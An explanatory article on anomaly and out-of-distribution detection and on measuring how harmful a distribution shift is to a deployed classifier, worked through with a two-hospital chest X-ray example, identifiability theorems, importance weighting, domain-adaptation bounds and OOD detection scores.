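# Anomaly detection on out-of-distribution data and the problem of measuring how harmful a distribution shift is

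## What anomalies, distribution shifts and harmful shifts are

Anomaly detection is the branch of statistics and machine learning that looks for observations that do not fit the rest. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann et al., 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". Banks use anomaly detectors to check card payments, factories use them to find damaged products, and engineers use them to monitor other machine learning models. A model's accuracy on test data is a fair guide to its accuracy in use only while new data come from the same distribution as the test data. An anomaly detector can often show that the distribution has changed, but it cannot in general show whether the model has become less accurate as a result, which is usually what the people relying on the model want to know.

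Ruff and colleagues trace formal definitions of "discordant observations" to the 19th century. The survey *Graph-based Anomaly Detection and Description* (2014) quotes Douglas Hawkins's 1980 definition of an outlier as an observation that differs so much from others that one suspects a different mechanism produced it. The worry about deployed models is more recent. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed distributional shift among five practical research problems. They warned that a model on unfamiliar data may perform badly and also wrongly estimate that it performs well, while its operators have few or no correct labels. In the 2019 version of *Failing Loudly* (2018), Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton set out to detect shifts and also to quantify how harmful they are, which they called "shift malignancy". The research agenda *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*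 (2021) still called for methods to tell a negligible anomaly from a hazardous one.

### One classifier, two hospitals

Suppose Hospital A trains a classifier to tell pneumonia from healthy lungs in chest X-rays, tests it on its own patients, and gives it to Hospital B. There are real cases like this. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) tested pneumonia classifiers across three hospital systems, using 158,323 radiographs.

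Each hospital produces pairs of an image, X, and its correct label, Y, with certain frequencies. Hospital A's frequencies are the source distribution, P, and Hospital B's are the target distribution, Q. A distribution shift is any difference between P and Q, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one from a distribution other than the source. Shifts are usually classified by which part of the distribution changes.

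| Type | What changes | What stays fixed | Example at Hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often each kind of image appears | The chance of pneumonia, given the image | The patients are older |
| Label shift | How common pneumonia is | What each class looks like on an X-ray | An epidemic raises pneumonia from 10% of patients to 30% |
| Concept shift | The label that goes with a given image | Possibly the images | Radiologists apply a stricter criterion for pneumonia |
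| Semantic shift | The set of classes | Possibly the images of the old classes | Some patients have tuberculosis, for which the classifier has no label |

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, give these types clinical names. Covariate shift corresponds roughly to their population shift, label shift to prevalence shift, and concept shift to annotation shift. They add acquisition shift, where a different scanner or protocol records the same anatomy differently, and manifestation shift, where the disease takes a different form in the body. Researchers often classify a change of scanner as covariate shift, which is correct only if a given image still implies the same chance of pneumonia.

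The types overlap more than the table suggests. When a disease becomes more common, the chance that a given image shows it can also change, even if the disease looks the same as before. Suppose an X-ray pattern is nine times as common in pneumonia as in healthy lungs. If 10% of patients have pneumonia, an image with that pattern has a 50% chance of showing pneumonia. If 30% have it, the chance is about 79%.

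In practice, several shifts can also occur at once. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* tested models from Duke at other sites, found that performance dropped, and judged all five of Castro and colleagues' types of shift relevant. Cancer was present in 36 of 78 cases in the Duke test data, 27 of 103 at Emory and 447 of 449 in a third dataset, iCAD; the Emory patients were also younger. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, give the example of epidemics, in which flu season changes how common a disease is while mutations and partly effective vaccines change its symptoms, so neither the covariate nor the label assumption holds. A hospital without labels cannot check the covariate assumption, because the assumption concerns the missing labels.

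Studies also differ on which shifts make an input OOD. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) focuses mainly on semantic shift, because a classifier cannot correctly label a class it never learned. According to the paper, covariate shift is more often used to test whether a model generalises. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) covers both semantic and covariate shift but leaves out label shift. Two detectors can therefore both score well on "OOD detection" even though they were tested on different kinds of shift.

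### Unusual, changed, or harmful

Hospital B might want to know whether one X-ray is unusual, whether its X-rays as a whole differ from Hospital A's, or whether the classifier now makes more mistakes.

Anomaly detection checks a single X-ray. It fits a model of normal data, scores how far the new image departs from that model, and flags the image if the score passes a threshold. Ruff and colleagues formally define anomalies as all points where the probability density of normal data is at or below some small value. To find out whether the X-rays as a whole have changed, the hospital needs a batch of them and a two-sample test, which is a statistical test of whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. Rabanser and colleagues note that with a batch of one, the problem reduces to anomaly detection. To find out about mistakes, the hospital needs the classifier's predictions and the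 correct labels, or some substitute for the labels.

The answers to these questions can easily differ. A threshold that flags the most unusual 1% of Hospital A's images will keep flagging about 1% of them even if the distribution never shifts. When an epidemic triples the share of pneumonia, the distribution has changed, although every image may resemble hundreds in the training set. If Hospital B's radiologists adopt a stricter diagnostic criterion, the classifier's errors can rise even though the images haven't changed.

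A real shift can also leave a model's performance unchanged. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* with two public chest X-ray classifiers. Each classifier turns an image into 1,024 internal features, and a final linear layer turns the features into scores for diseases. The researchers moved the features only in directions that the final layer ignores, so all 18 outputs stayed the same to within about 4 parts in 100 trillion. A shift test on a compressed version of the features raised an alarm in all six trials, while a test on five of the output scores raised none. Because the researchers changed features inside the network, in a way no scanner could reproduce as precisely, the experiment doesn't show how often harmless alarms occur in a clinic. It does show that an alarm can be statistically correct and carry no information about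 errors. In a less artificial example from Rabanser and colleagues, tests detected a change in the angle of photographed objects that left accuracy intact.

### Two jobs for an anomaly detector

In the hospital case so far, the detector picks out the images that a radiologist, rather than the classifier, should read. This is the usual purpose of OOD detection, a term that Yang and colleagues date to 2017. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* likewise describes anomaly detectors as warning human operators, who can then step in.

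In other applications, the anomaly detector performs the main task itself instead of monitoring a second model. Suppose Hospital A fits a detector to healthy chest X-rays alone and uses it to flag disease of any kind. The detector can fail when the healthy images themselves change, which is called normality shift. Ruff and colleagues warn that learning a model of normal data and treating departures from it as anomalies becomes problematic under this shift, and they mention lighting and recording devices from different manufacturers as causes. At Hospital B, which has a new scanner, every healthy patient may look abnormal to the detector.

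When a detector is used to warn of shifts in a classifier's inputs, it is correct to flag the new scanner, though the warning may be useless if the classifier still works well. When a detector is used to find disease, flagging a healthy patient because of the new scanner is an error, and this false alarm is itself the harm the shift causes.

### Malignancy: the size of the harm

To measure harm one needs a loss function, a rule that assigns a cost to each prediction once the correct label is known. The simplest gives 1 to a wrong answer and 0 to a right one. The average loss of a model f over the source distribution is its source risk, R_P(f), and the average over the target distribution is its target risk, R_Q(f). The malignancy of the shift is the difference:

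R_Q(f) − R_P(f)

Podkopaev and Ramdas call a shift harmful when R_Q(f) exceeds R_P(f) by more than a tolerance that the user sets in advance, for instance ten points of accuracy. Any other shift is benign, including one that improves the model. They also allow a relative tolerance, and the choice can change whether a shift counts as harmful. A rise in error from 2% to 4% is benign under an absolute tolerance of five points but harmful under a relative tolerance of 50%. Later work on monitoring, including *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) and *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), also focuses on the rise in expected loss.

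Malignancy belongs to a shift and a model together. Suppose 80% of Hospital A's patients are under 60, against 40% at Hospital B, and each age group's X-rays look the same at both hospitals. Three classifiers have identical accuracy at Hospital A:

| Classifier | Error, under 60 | Error, 60 and over | Error at A | Error at B | Malignancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 8% | 14% | +6 points |
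| 2 | 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% | 0 |
| 3 | 9% | 4% | 8% | 6% | −2 points |

For each classifier, the malignancy of the shift is the sum, over all groups, of the change in the group's share times the classifier's error in that group. The shift is harmful when a larger share of patients comes from groups where that classifier is weak. A test that compares only the two hospitals' images gives the same result for all three classifiers because it doesn't use them. Measures of the distance between distributions have the same limitation. Total variation distance, a common one, is 0.4 for the age groups here whichever classifier is used, and it has no sign. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), on models for tabular data, contrasts such an "unsigned" measure with the accuracy gap and reports shifts in income and hospital-readmission data where the distributions differed but the shift was not harmful.

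Podkopaev and Ramdas give an example of benign label shift. Two classes form round clouds of points, with centres four standard deviations apart, and the share of one class falls from 70% to 30%. A boundary halfway between the centres misclassifies about 2.3% of each class, so its error stays at about 2.3% for any mixture of the two. A boundary closer to one centre would misclassify that class more often than the other, so its error would change with the mixture.

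### The loss decides what counts as harm

Average accuracy can barely change when accuracy falls sharply for a small group. If accuracy falls by 10 points among 5% of patients and holds steady for everyone else, overall accuracy falls by 0.5 points. If a shift counts as harmful only when overall accuracy falls by more than one point, accuracy for those patients could fall by 20 points without the shift counting as harmful. This problem is realistic. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* simulated shifts towards patients with other illnesses and towards lower-quality images, and found considerable drops in performance in both groups. Hospitals may not routinely record other illnesses or image quality, and without those records they could not calculate accuracy for these groups even if they had every label.

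Average accuracy also weights all mistakes equally. Suppose the classifier misses 20 pneumonias and raises 80 false alarms per 1,000 patients at Hospital A, and misses 50 with 40 false alarms at Hospital B. Errors drop from 100 to 90, so the shift looks slightly beneficial. But if a missed pneumonia is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, a loss that weights errors by harm rises from 280 units to 540, which makes the shift a serious one.

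Some users rely on the probability the classifier reports, not only its final answer. They need that probability to be calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the images given a 70% chance of pneumonia should show it. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* identifies calibration as especially sensitive to differences in prevalence. The earlier arithmetic shows why, since a classifier that still reports 50% for a pattern that now means 79% is badly off. Badea and colleagues found that the measures can disagree. When they added the same constant to a disease's score for every patient, the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, got slightly worse, but the ranking of patients by risk did not change. Calibration error even fell in 22 of 60 combinations of classifier and image distortion.

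When someone is trying to defeat the model, average performance on ordinary inputs may be the wrong measure. A malware detector can keep 99% accuracy on everyday files while missing every file from one attacker. A better loss in this case is the attacker's success rate on inputs they choose.

### Counting alarms

Researchers grade detectors by two rates. The true positive rate is the share of cases that should raise an alarm and do. The false positive rate is the share that should not and do. Suppose 1,000 X-rays reach Hospital B, of which 100 show diseases absent from the training data, and the guard runs at either of two thresholds:

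| | Flagged, of 100 unfamiliar | Flagged, of 900 familiar | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold | 80 | 90 | 80% | 10% |
| Low threshold | 95 | 270 | 95% | 30% |

Lowering the threshold catches 15 more unfamiliar images but also causes 180 more false alarms. Which setting is better depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a wasted reading.

To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every threshold and take the area under the curve, the AUROC. It equals the probability that the detector gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. A detector that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Straight lines through the two settings above give an area of about 0.90. (Yang and colleagues count normal data as the positive class, so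 their two rates describe the opposite groups.)

An AUROC of 0.90 may make a detector seem more useful on the ward than it is, because AUROC doesn't account for how rare the positive cases are. If only 10 of the 1,000 images were unfamiliar, the high threshold would yield 8 correct alarms and 99 false ones. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* calls for low false alarm rates because too many false alarms cause alarm fatigue in operators.

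What the researchers counted as positive matters even more. A detector might separate images from Hospital B's scanner from those from Hospital A's with an AUROC of 0.90. If the classifier is equally accurate on both scanners and its mistakes are unrelated to the detector's score, the detector has an AUROC of 0.5 for finding those mistakes.

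## What theory says about measuring harm without labels

Hospital B typically has the classifier, labelled images from Hospital A, and unlabelled images of its own. It can work out the classifier's accuracy on its own images from these only if it also assumes something about how its labels relate to its images. Two reasonable assumptions can give very different estimates of that accuracy from the same data.

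### One set of images, two accuracies

Suppose the classifier uses one feature of each X-ray, x, which is 1 if the lung shows an opaque patch and 0 if it doesn't. It predicts pneumonia whenever x is 1. Half of Hospital A's patients have pneumonia. The patch appears in 90% of the patients with pneumonia and 30% of the healthy patients, so the classifier is correct for 90% of the sick patients and 70% of the healthy ones, or 80% overall.

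The patch appears in 78% of images at Hospital B, against 60% at Hospital A. This change is easy to detect because, in a batch of 100 images, it is more than three and a half times the standard error. But the hospital has to make an assumption to find out how the change affects accuracy.

Under covariate shift, patients with the same image have the same chance of pneumonia at both hospitals. At Hospital A, 75% of patients with the patch have pneumonia and 87.5% of those without it are healthy. Accuracy at Hospital B is therefore 0.78 × 0.75 + 0.22 × 0.875 = 77.75%.

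Under label shift, pneumonia looks the same at both hospitals but its prevalence, π, changes. The patch rate must satisfy 0.9π + 0.3(1 − π) = 0.78, which gives π = 0.8. Accuracy is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 86%.

| Per 1,000 patients at Hospital B | Under covariate shift | Under label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, pneumonia (correct) | 585 | 720 |
| Patch, healthy (wrong) | 195 | 60 |
| No patch, pneumonia (wrong) | 27.5 | 80 |
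| No patch, healthy (correct) | 192.5 | 140 |
| Accuracy | 77.75% | 86% |

Both columns have 780 images with the patch and 220 without, so the unlabelled data are identical. Malignancy is +2.25 points in one column and −6 in the other. With a tolerance of two points, the same images are evidence of either a harmful shift or an improvement, depending on the assumption. Another million unlabelled images would only make the 78% estimate more precise. With no assumption, accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%, because every patient with the patch might be healthy and every patient without it sick, or the reverse.

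### The identifiability theorem

A quantity is identifiable if the available data and assumptions leave only one possible value for it. With unlimited data, we would know the source distribution of inputs and labels, p(x, y), and the target distribution of inputs, q(x), exactly. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on the target is then identifiable if and only if these two distributions and the assumptions about the shift together leave only one possible q(y|x), the target distribution's probability of each label given the input.

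One direction is easy to prove. The classifier's error is the probability that the label differs from its prediction, averaged over the target inputs. If only one q(y|x) is possible, everything in that average is known, so we can compute the error.

For the other direction, suppose that two versions of q(y|x) are both possible, and that they differ on some inputs that occur in the target. Take two classes and build a classifier as follows:

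1. Where version one gives class 1 a higher probability than version two does, predict class 0.
2. Where version one gives class 1 a lower probability, predict class 1.
3. Everywhere else, predict anything.

This classifier is more likely to be wrong under version one on every input where the versions differ, and its chance of error is the same under both on all other inputs. Its total error is therefore higher under version one. But the available data are the same under both versions, so nobody could use them to tell which error is the true one.

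In the hospital example, pneumonia is more likely under label shift than under covariate shift, both with the patch (92% against 75%) and without it (36% against 12.5%). The recipe gives a classifier that labels everyone healthy. Its accuracy is 20% under label shift and 38.75% under covariate shift.

Therefore, no single method can estimate accuracy correctly under every kind of shift. A method that receives identical data in two situations must return the same estimate in both, so if the accuracies differ, the estimate is wrong in at least one. Garg and colleagues conclude that every estimator depends on some assumption about the shift, even if unstated. They accept that this applies to their own estimator, Average Thresholded Confidence, which predicts accuracy from the share of inputs on which the model's confidence exceeds a threshold.

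The theorem concerns an arbitrary classifier; the accuracy of one particular classifier can be identifiable even when the labels are not. Garg and colleagues illustrate their corollary with two bell-shaped classes, but wrongly state that covariate shift and label shift give different errors for every classifier. One term in their derivation has the wrong sign, which hides cases where two effects cancel. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's example of two round clouds, with equally common classes in the source and a boundary halfway between the centres, the error is about 2.3% under either assumption, whatever the new mix of classes. The theorem and the corollary still hold, because they need only one classifier whose error differs.

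Hospital B can only partly check which assumption holds. Label shift implies a patch rate between 30% and 90%, so a rate of 95% would rule it out. The check is stricter with whole images, because under label shift Hospital B's images must be a blend of Hospital A's pneumonia images and its healthy ones. But passing the check doesn't prove label shift, as the table shows. Covariate shift is even harder to refute, because it allows the frequencies of inputs to change in any way, as long as no new kind of input appears.

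### Importance weighting

When the hospital is willing to assume covariate shift, it can estimate target risk by reweighting the source data. Target risk is an average over target cases:

R_Q(f) = Σ q(x, y) · loss(f(x), y)

Multiplying and dividing by p(x, y) turns it into an average over source cases:

R_Q(f) = Σ p(x, y) · [q(x, y) / p(x, y)] · loss(f(x), y)

The ratio in brackets equals q(x)q(y|x) / p(x)p(y|x). Under covariate shift q(y|x) and p(y|x) are equal and cancel, which leaves

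R_Q(f) = E_P[ (q(x) / p(x)) · loss(f(x), y) ]

Every term on the right comes from labelled source data or unlabelled target data. In the example, images with the patch get a weight of 0.78/0.60 = 1.3 and images without it get 0.22/0.40 = 0.55. At Hospital A, 15% of patients are healthy with the patch and 5% are sick without it. The weighted error is 0.15 × 1.3 + 0.05 × 0.55 = 22.25%, which matches the accuracy of 77.75%.

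Under label shift, the same algebra reduces the weights to the ratio of class frequencies, q(y)/p(y). The weights are 1.6 for pneumonia and 0.4 for healthy patients, which gives a weighted error of 14%. The hospital can't observe q(y), so it has to infer it from the images, as in the equation for π. This works only if the classes look different enough. If the patch had been equally common in sick and healthy patients, its frequency would have carried no information about prevalence.

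Importance weighting under covariate shift also needs the target to lie within the source's support, meaning that every kind of input in the target must have some probability in the source. Where p(x) is zero, the ratio is undefined, and Hospital A has no labelled images of that kind to reweight. These gaps are common in high-dimensional data such as images. Suppose 90% of Hospital B's images lie within the support and the weighted error among them is 8%. Those images contribute 7.2 points to the overall error, and the remaining 10% could contribute anything from 0 to 10 points, so the overall error is between 7.2% and 17.2%. If the remaining images show tuberculosis, the classifier gets them all wrong and the error is 17.2%. If they are ordinary chests from an unfamiliar scanner, the error could be anywhere in that range.

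Even inside the support, large weights make the estimate noisy. With n labelled source cases and weights w(x) = q(x)/p(x), the variance of the estimate is

(E_P[w² · loss²] − R_Q²) / n

Suppose children are 1% of Hospital A's patients and half of Hospital B's, and the classifier errs on 20% of children and 5% of adults. The true error at Hospital B is 12.5%. Reweighting Hospital A's data to match Hospital B gives each child a weight of 50. A sample of 1,000 labelled images from Hospital A includes about ten children, and each mistake on a child adds five percentage points to the estimate. The standard error is about 7 points, against about 1 point for 1,000 labelled images from Hospital B. Even with the weights known exactly, the 1,000 labels from Hospital A give about the same precision as 22 labels from Hospital B.

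The harm of a shift can be hardest to estimate when the shift is most obvious. If a detector can separate the two hospitals' images perfectly, their distributions do not overlap, so weighting cannot measure the harm of the detected shift.

### Harm depends on the mistakes

*When to Trust a PFN*, which introduced a shift detector called CALD, gives another way to write the size of the harm. Let M be the set of all input-label pairs that the classifier gets wrong, which the paper calls the mistake region. If every mistake costs 1, risk is the probability of M, so

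R_Q(f) − R_P(f) = Q(M) − P(M)

*When to Trust a PFN* derives this from a ratio of densities, so it requires the target to lie within the source's support. The form above doesn't require this because it follows directly from the definition of an error rate.

The identity shows how a large shift can be harmless, since probability can move among correctly classified cases, or among misclassified ones, without changing the total probability of M. That is why the earlier shift in patients' ages left Classifier 2's error at 8%. If probability moves out of M, accuracy rises. In the Adult Income data, one of the benign shifts mentioned earlier, accuracy rose 9.4 points. The paper attributes this to a lower rate of high incomes in the shifted group, women, which made predictions of low income right more often.

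The paper also shows that the change in accuracy is at most twice the total variation distance. The factor of two is unnecessary because total variation is the largest change in the probability of any set, including M. More importantly, the distance is between joint distributions of inputs and labels, so the bound does not hold for the distance between the distributions of images alone.

The authors draw a broad conclusion from the identity: no "feature-space monitor" can track harm perfectly. They mean a monitor that uses the model's internal features and has no target labels. The identity alone doesn't support this. Under covariate shift, every input x has a fixed chance of error, m(x), which labelled source data can reveal, and

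R_Q(f) = Σ q(x) · m(x)

In the hospital example, m(x) is 25% for images with the patch and 12.5% for images without it. A monitor that averaged these values over incoming images would report 22.25%, which is exactly right. With enough data and a target within the source's support, such a monitor would track harm perfectly under any covariate shift. Pure label shift and concept shift are outside the test's stated scope, so covariate shift is a central case for it.

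Their appendix estimates harm without labels by measuring the fall in the model's average confidence. They prove that this estimate approaches the true drop in accuracy as several calibration errors shrink to zero. One condition is that, on inputs far from the source, the model's confidence in its prediction matches how often that class occurs in the target. Nobody can check this without target labels. In the hospital example, a model that reports 75% confidence with the patch and 87.5% without it is perfectly calibrated at Hospital A. Its average confidence at Hospital B is 77.75%, which matches its accuracy under covariate shift but is 8.25 points too low under label shift, where calibration fails.

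A narrower version of the paper's conclusion does follow from the identifiability theorem. If any kind of shift is possible, no label-free monitor can track harm perfectly, because its output must be the same for both columns of the table. A monitor that reacts to movement anywhere in feature space will also raise alarms about movement outside M, as the paper says CALD does.

A covariate shift in the images may not be a covariate shift in the features. For example, if the features omit a patient's age, and age affects the chance of pneumonia, then the chance of pneumonia given the features can change when the mix of ages changes. Garg and colleagues give a condition that avoids this problem: the features must contain all the information in the input that helps predict the label.

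### Bounds based on distance

An older line of theory tries to bound target error using the distance between source and target inputs. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, start from such a bound, published in 2006, and show why its ingredients are hard to do without. (They call the source Q and the target P, the reverse of the usage here.)

Take a set H of two-class classifiers, for instance all those with a straight-line boundary. For any two of them, measure how often they disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. Let D be the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs in H. Let λ, the joint error, be the lowest total of source error and target error that any single member of H achieves. Then for every f in H,

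R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + D + λ

To prove this, let f* be the classifier that achieves λ.

1. Whenever f is wrong on a target case, either f* is wrong too or the two disagree. So R_Q(f) is at most R_Q(f*) plus their disagreement rate on the target.
2. Their disagreement rate on the target is at most their disagreement rate on the source plus D.
3. When they disagree on a source case, one of them is wrong. So their disagreement rate on the source is at most R_P(f) + R_P(f*).

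Adding these up gives the bound, since R_P(f*) + R_Q(f*) = λ. Ben-David and colleagues use a distance equal to 2D, which makes their version looser.

Unlabelled data are enough to estimate D, but λ includes an error on the target, so it depends on target labels. In the hospital example there are only four possible classifiers: predict x, predict its opposite, always predict pneumonia, or never predict it. D is 0.18. The joint error λ is 0.4225 under covariate shift and 0.34 under label shift, and we can't determine which value is right from unlabelled images. The bound is also very loose here, since it guarantees an error of at most 80.25% under covariate shift, when the actual error is 22.25%.

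Ben-David and colleagues then asked whether a cleverer algorithm could get by with fewer assumptions. They considered any method that learns a classifier from labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and proved two results:

- Covariate shift and a small distance between the inputs do not guarantee success.
- Covariate shift and a small λ do not guarantee success either.

In each case, for any algorithm and any sample sizes, there is a target on which the learned classifier has, with probability at least one half, an error of at least 50%. A small distance and a small λ are sufficient together, with or without covariate shift.

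A classifier that is perfect on the source can fail on the target even when their input distributions are close. In a simple example, 200 points lie along a line, numbered from 0 to 199. The source contains only the odd points, all labelled 0, and the target contains only the even points. The share of points in any interval differs by at most 1% between source and target, so by this measure the inputs are almost identical. Covariate shift holds whatever the target labels are, because no point appears in both distributions. A classifier that always predicts 0 is therefore perfect on the target if every even point is labelled 0, and always wrong if every even point is labelled 1. Whatever an algorithm predicts, its error rates on these two possible targets add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more.

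The source and target in the example have no points in common, but Ben-David and colleagues argue that the példa does not depend on this. If each missing point is given a tiny probability in the source, the supports coincide, but a realistic sample will probably still contain none of those points. For the theorem about small λ, they use distributions that are far apart on part of the line. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) takes that result as evidence that the input distributions need to be close even when covariate shift holds and λ is small.

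They also show that reweighting can succeed on one task and fail on another that looks the same without target labels. Source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere. The target inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1. The classifiers in H predict 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. On the source, the best threshold is 0.7, so the classifier predicts 0 for the entire target. Importance weighting estimates its target error at 100%, because all the source labels between 0.9 and 1 are 1. If covariate shift holds, the target labels are also 1, so the estimate is right and retraining on reweighted data reduces the error to nearly zero. If the target labels are 0 instead, the original classifier makes no errors on the target, and retraining raises the error to nearly 100%.

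These theorems are about learning a new classifier, while Hospital B wants to estimate the error of an existing one. But a method that could accurately estimate the target error of every classifier in H could also be used for learning, by choosing the classifier with the lowest estimate. Since no algorithm can always learn under these assumptions, no method can always accurately estimate the target error of every classifier in H under them either.

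### What labels buy

In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) ask how many target labels are needed for a related task. Some classifiers return a set of plausible labels instead of one, such as "pneumonia or healthy" for an unclear image, using a separate threshold for each class to determine whether to include it. The set should contain the true label at least, say, 90% of the time within every class, while staying as small as possible.

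A set that always lists every class meets the 90% requirement without any labels, but it is useless. The hard part is finding the smallest thresholds that work. Han and colleagues construct two targets with the same labelled source and the same unlabelled inputs but different correct thresholds for some class. Any label-free rule that meets the requirement on both must return larger sets than necessary on one of them. Even unlimited unlabelled data do not help, because they do not show which inputs belong to which class. Han and colleagues stress that this does not rule out label-free guarantees under covariate shift, label shift or another assumption that links source to target.

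The problem becomes solvable with target labels. If the confidence level is fixed and the labeller collects a set number of cases from each class, the number of labels needed for K classes and a tolerance of ε in every threshold grows in proportion to K · log K / ε². Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of labels, and going from 10 classes to 100 multiplies it by 20.

Their method also needs a minimum number of labels for each class. With fewer, it includes that class in every set. For 90% coverage in every class, with 95% confidence overall, the minimum is 42 labels per class for two classes and 79 per class for 100 classes. Reaching the minimum can take much longer for a rare class. If 10% of patients have pneumonia and the hospital labels images as they arrive, it must label 420 images on average to find 42 cases.

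These figures are for class-by-class thresholds, which are more demanding than overall accuracy. About 250 randomly chosen target labels are enough to estimate the accuracy of a single classifier to within 5 points with 95% confidence, if the classifier is right about 80% of the time. This number doesn't depend on the type or size of the shift. A random sample of that size would separate the two columns of the hospital table fairly well, which no quantity of unlabelled images could do.

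### What the theorems leave open

The impossibility results are about worst cases. They show that some assumption is necessary, but not that estimates based on a sensible assumption will usually be wrong. Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, argue that bounds based on distance are often too pessimistic, since many models work well on targets that differ considerably from their training data. They assume instead that, for at least one of a known set of features, similar values imply the same label across source and target. They then work out what data are needed to find such a feature.

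In an X-ray version of their example, suppose a classifier could rely on either lung opacity or image brightness, and at least one of them works at both hospitals.

- If brightness does not predict pneumonia at Hospital A, labelled source data are enough to reject it.
- If both features predict pneumonia at Hospital A, but Hospital B's images are all brighter than any at Hospital A, unlabelled images from Hospital B are enough to reject brightness.
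- If both features predict pneumonia at Hospital A and take familiar values at Hospital B, but imply different labels there, the hospital needs some target labels to choose between them.

In the second case, the raw images at the two hospitals may not overlap, so importance weighting on them would fail. Lung opacity is still a useful feature at both hospitals. The guarantees require large samples and well-separated classes. They also depend on the assumption that one of the features works, which unlabelled data cannot confirm.

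Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, even under very strong assumptions, the total number of examples a learner needs can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. But in some settings most of those examples can be unlabelled target data, and the learner needs only as many labelled source examples as ordinary learning requires.

A hospital that doesn't trust any exact assumption can still use a weaker one and report a range. Suppose Hospital B assumes that the chance of pneumonia for a given image differs from Hospital A's by at most five percentage points. The accuracy of 77.75% under covariate shift then becomes a range from 72.75% to 82.75%. Compared with 80% at Hospital A, the worst possible drop is 7.25 points. If the hospital tolerates a drop of ten points, it can call the shift benign without labels, but if it tolerates only five,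 it needs either labels or a stronger assumption.

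## Benchmark experiments on flagging single out-of-distribution inputs

Hospital B can run an OOD detector without estimating its classifier's accuracy. The detector scores how unusual each incoming X-ray is, and the hospital sends the most unusual ones to a radiologist. Researchers have proposed dozens of such scores and compared them on shared benchmarks, where the best AUROCs exceed 0.95. These benchmarks test how well a score separates two sets of inputs that researchers chose in advance, but usually not whether the classifier gets those inputs wrong.

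### How the scores work

A classifier's last layer produces one number for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the K logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the highest probability a classifier's softmax output gives to any class, and a low MSP is a reason to flag the input. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposed using it to detect both misclassified and out-of-distribution inputs, since both tend to have a lower MSP than correctly classified inputs.

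The energy score skips the softmax and uses log Σ_j exp(z_j), which is low when no class has a high logit. (Strictly, the energy is the negative of this quantity.) The two scores can disagree, as they do for these three X-rays:

| X-ray | Logit for pneumonia | Logit for healthy | MSP | log Σ exp(z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 0.98 | 6.02 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 0.98 | 2.02 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 0.50 | 6.69 |

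The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so X-rays 1 and 2 have the same MSP although X-ray 2 has much weaker evidence for either class. X-ray 3 has strong evidence for both classes. If the radiologist has time for only one image, MSP selects X-ray 3 and the energy score selects X-ray 2.

Other scores use the features, which are the numbers in the layer before the last. The Mahalanobis distance compares an image's features, h, with the average features μ_c of each class, and allows for how much the features normally vary and move together (their covariance, Σ):

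D(x) = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An image 4 units from the class average along the first feature scores (4/2)² = 4. An image only 2 units away along the second scores (2/0.5)² = 16, so it is more anomalous.

The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from h to the k-th closest training image in feature space. It makes no assumption about the shape of the classes, but it requires storing the features of the training images. A density score comes from a separate generative model that estimates the probability density p(x) of normal inputs. The detector flags inputs with a low density.

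All of these scores can work with a finished classifier, which is why researchers call most of them post-hoc. Outlier exposure changes the training instead. The developer collects example outliers and minimises

E_source[ CE(f(x), y) ] + α · E_outliers[ CE(f(x′), u) ]

CE is cross-entropy, and u is the uniform distribution, which gives each of the K classes probability 1/K. The first term is the usual training loss. The second pushes the classifier's predictions on the outliers towards u, so that their MSP is low. The weight α balances the two terms.

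### The standard benchmark

To test a score, researchers train a classifier on one dataset, which they treat as in-distribution. They then mix that dataset's test images with images from other datasets and calculate the score's AUROC for telling the two groups apart. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) standardised this procedure for about 40 methods, because earlier papers had used inconsistent datasets and some had tuned their detectors on the test data.

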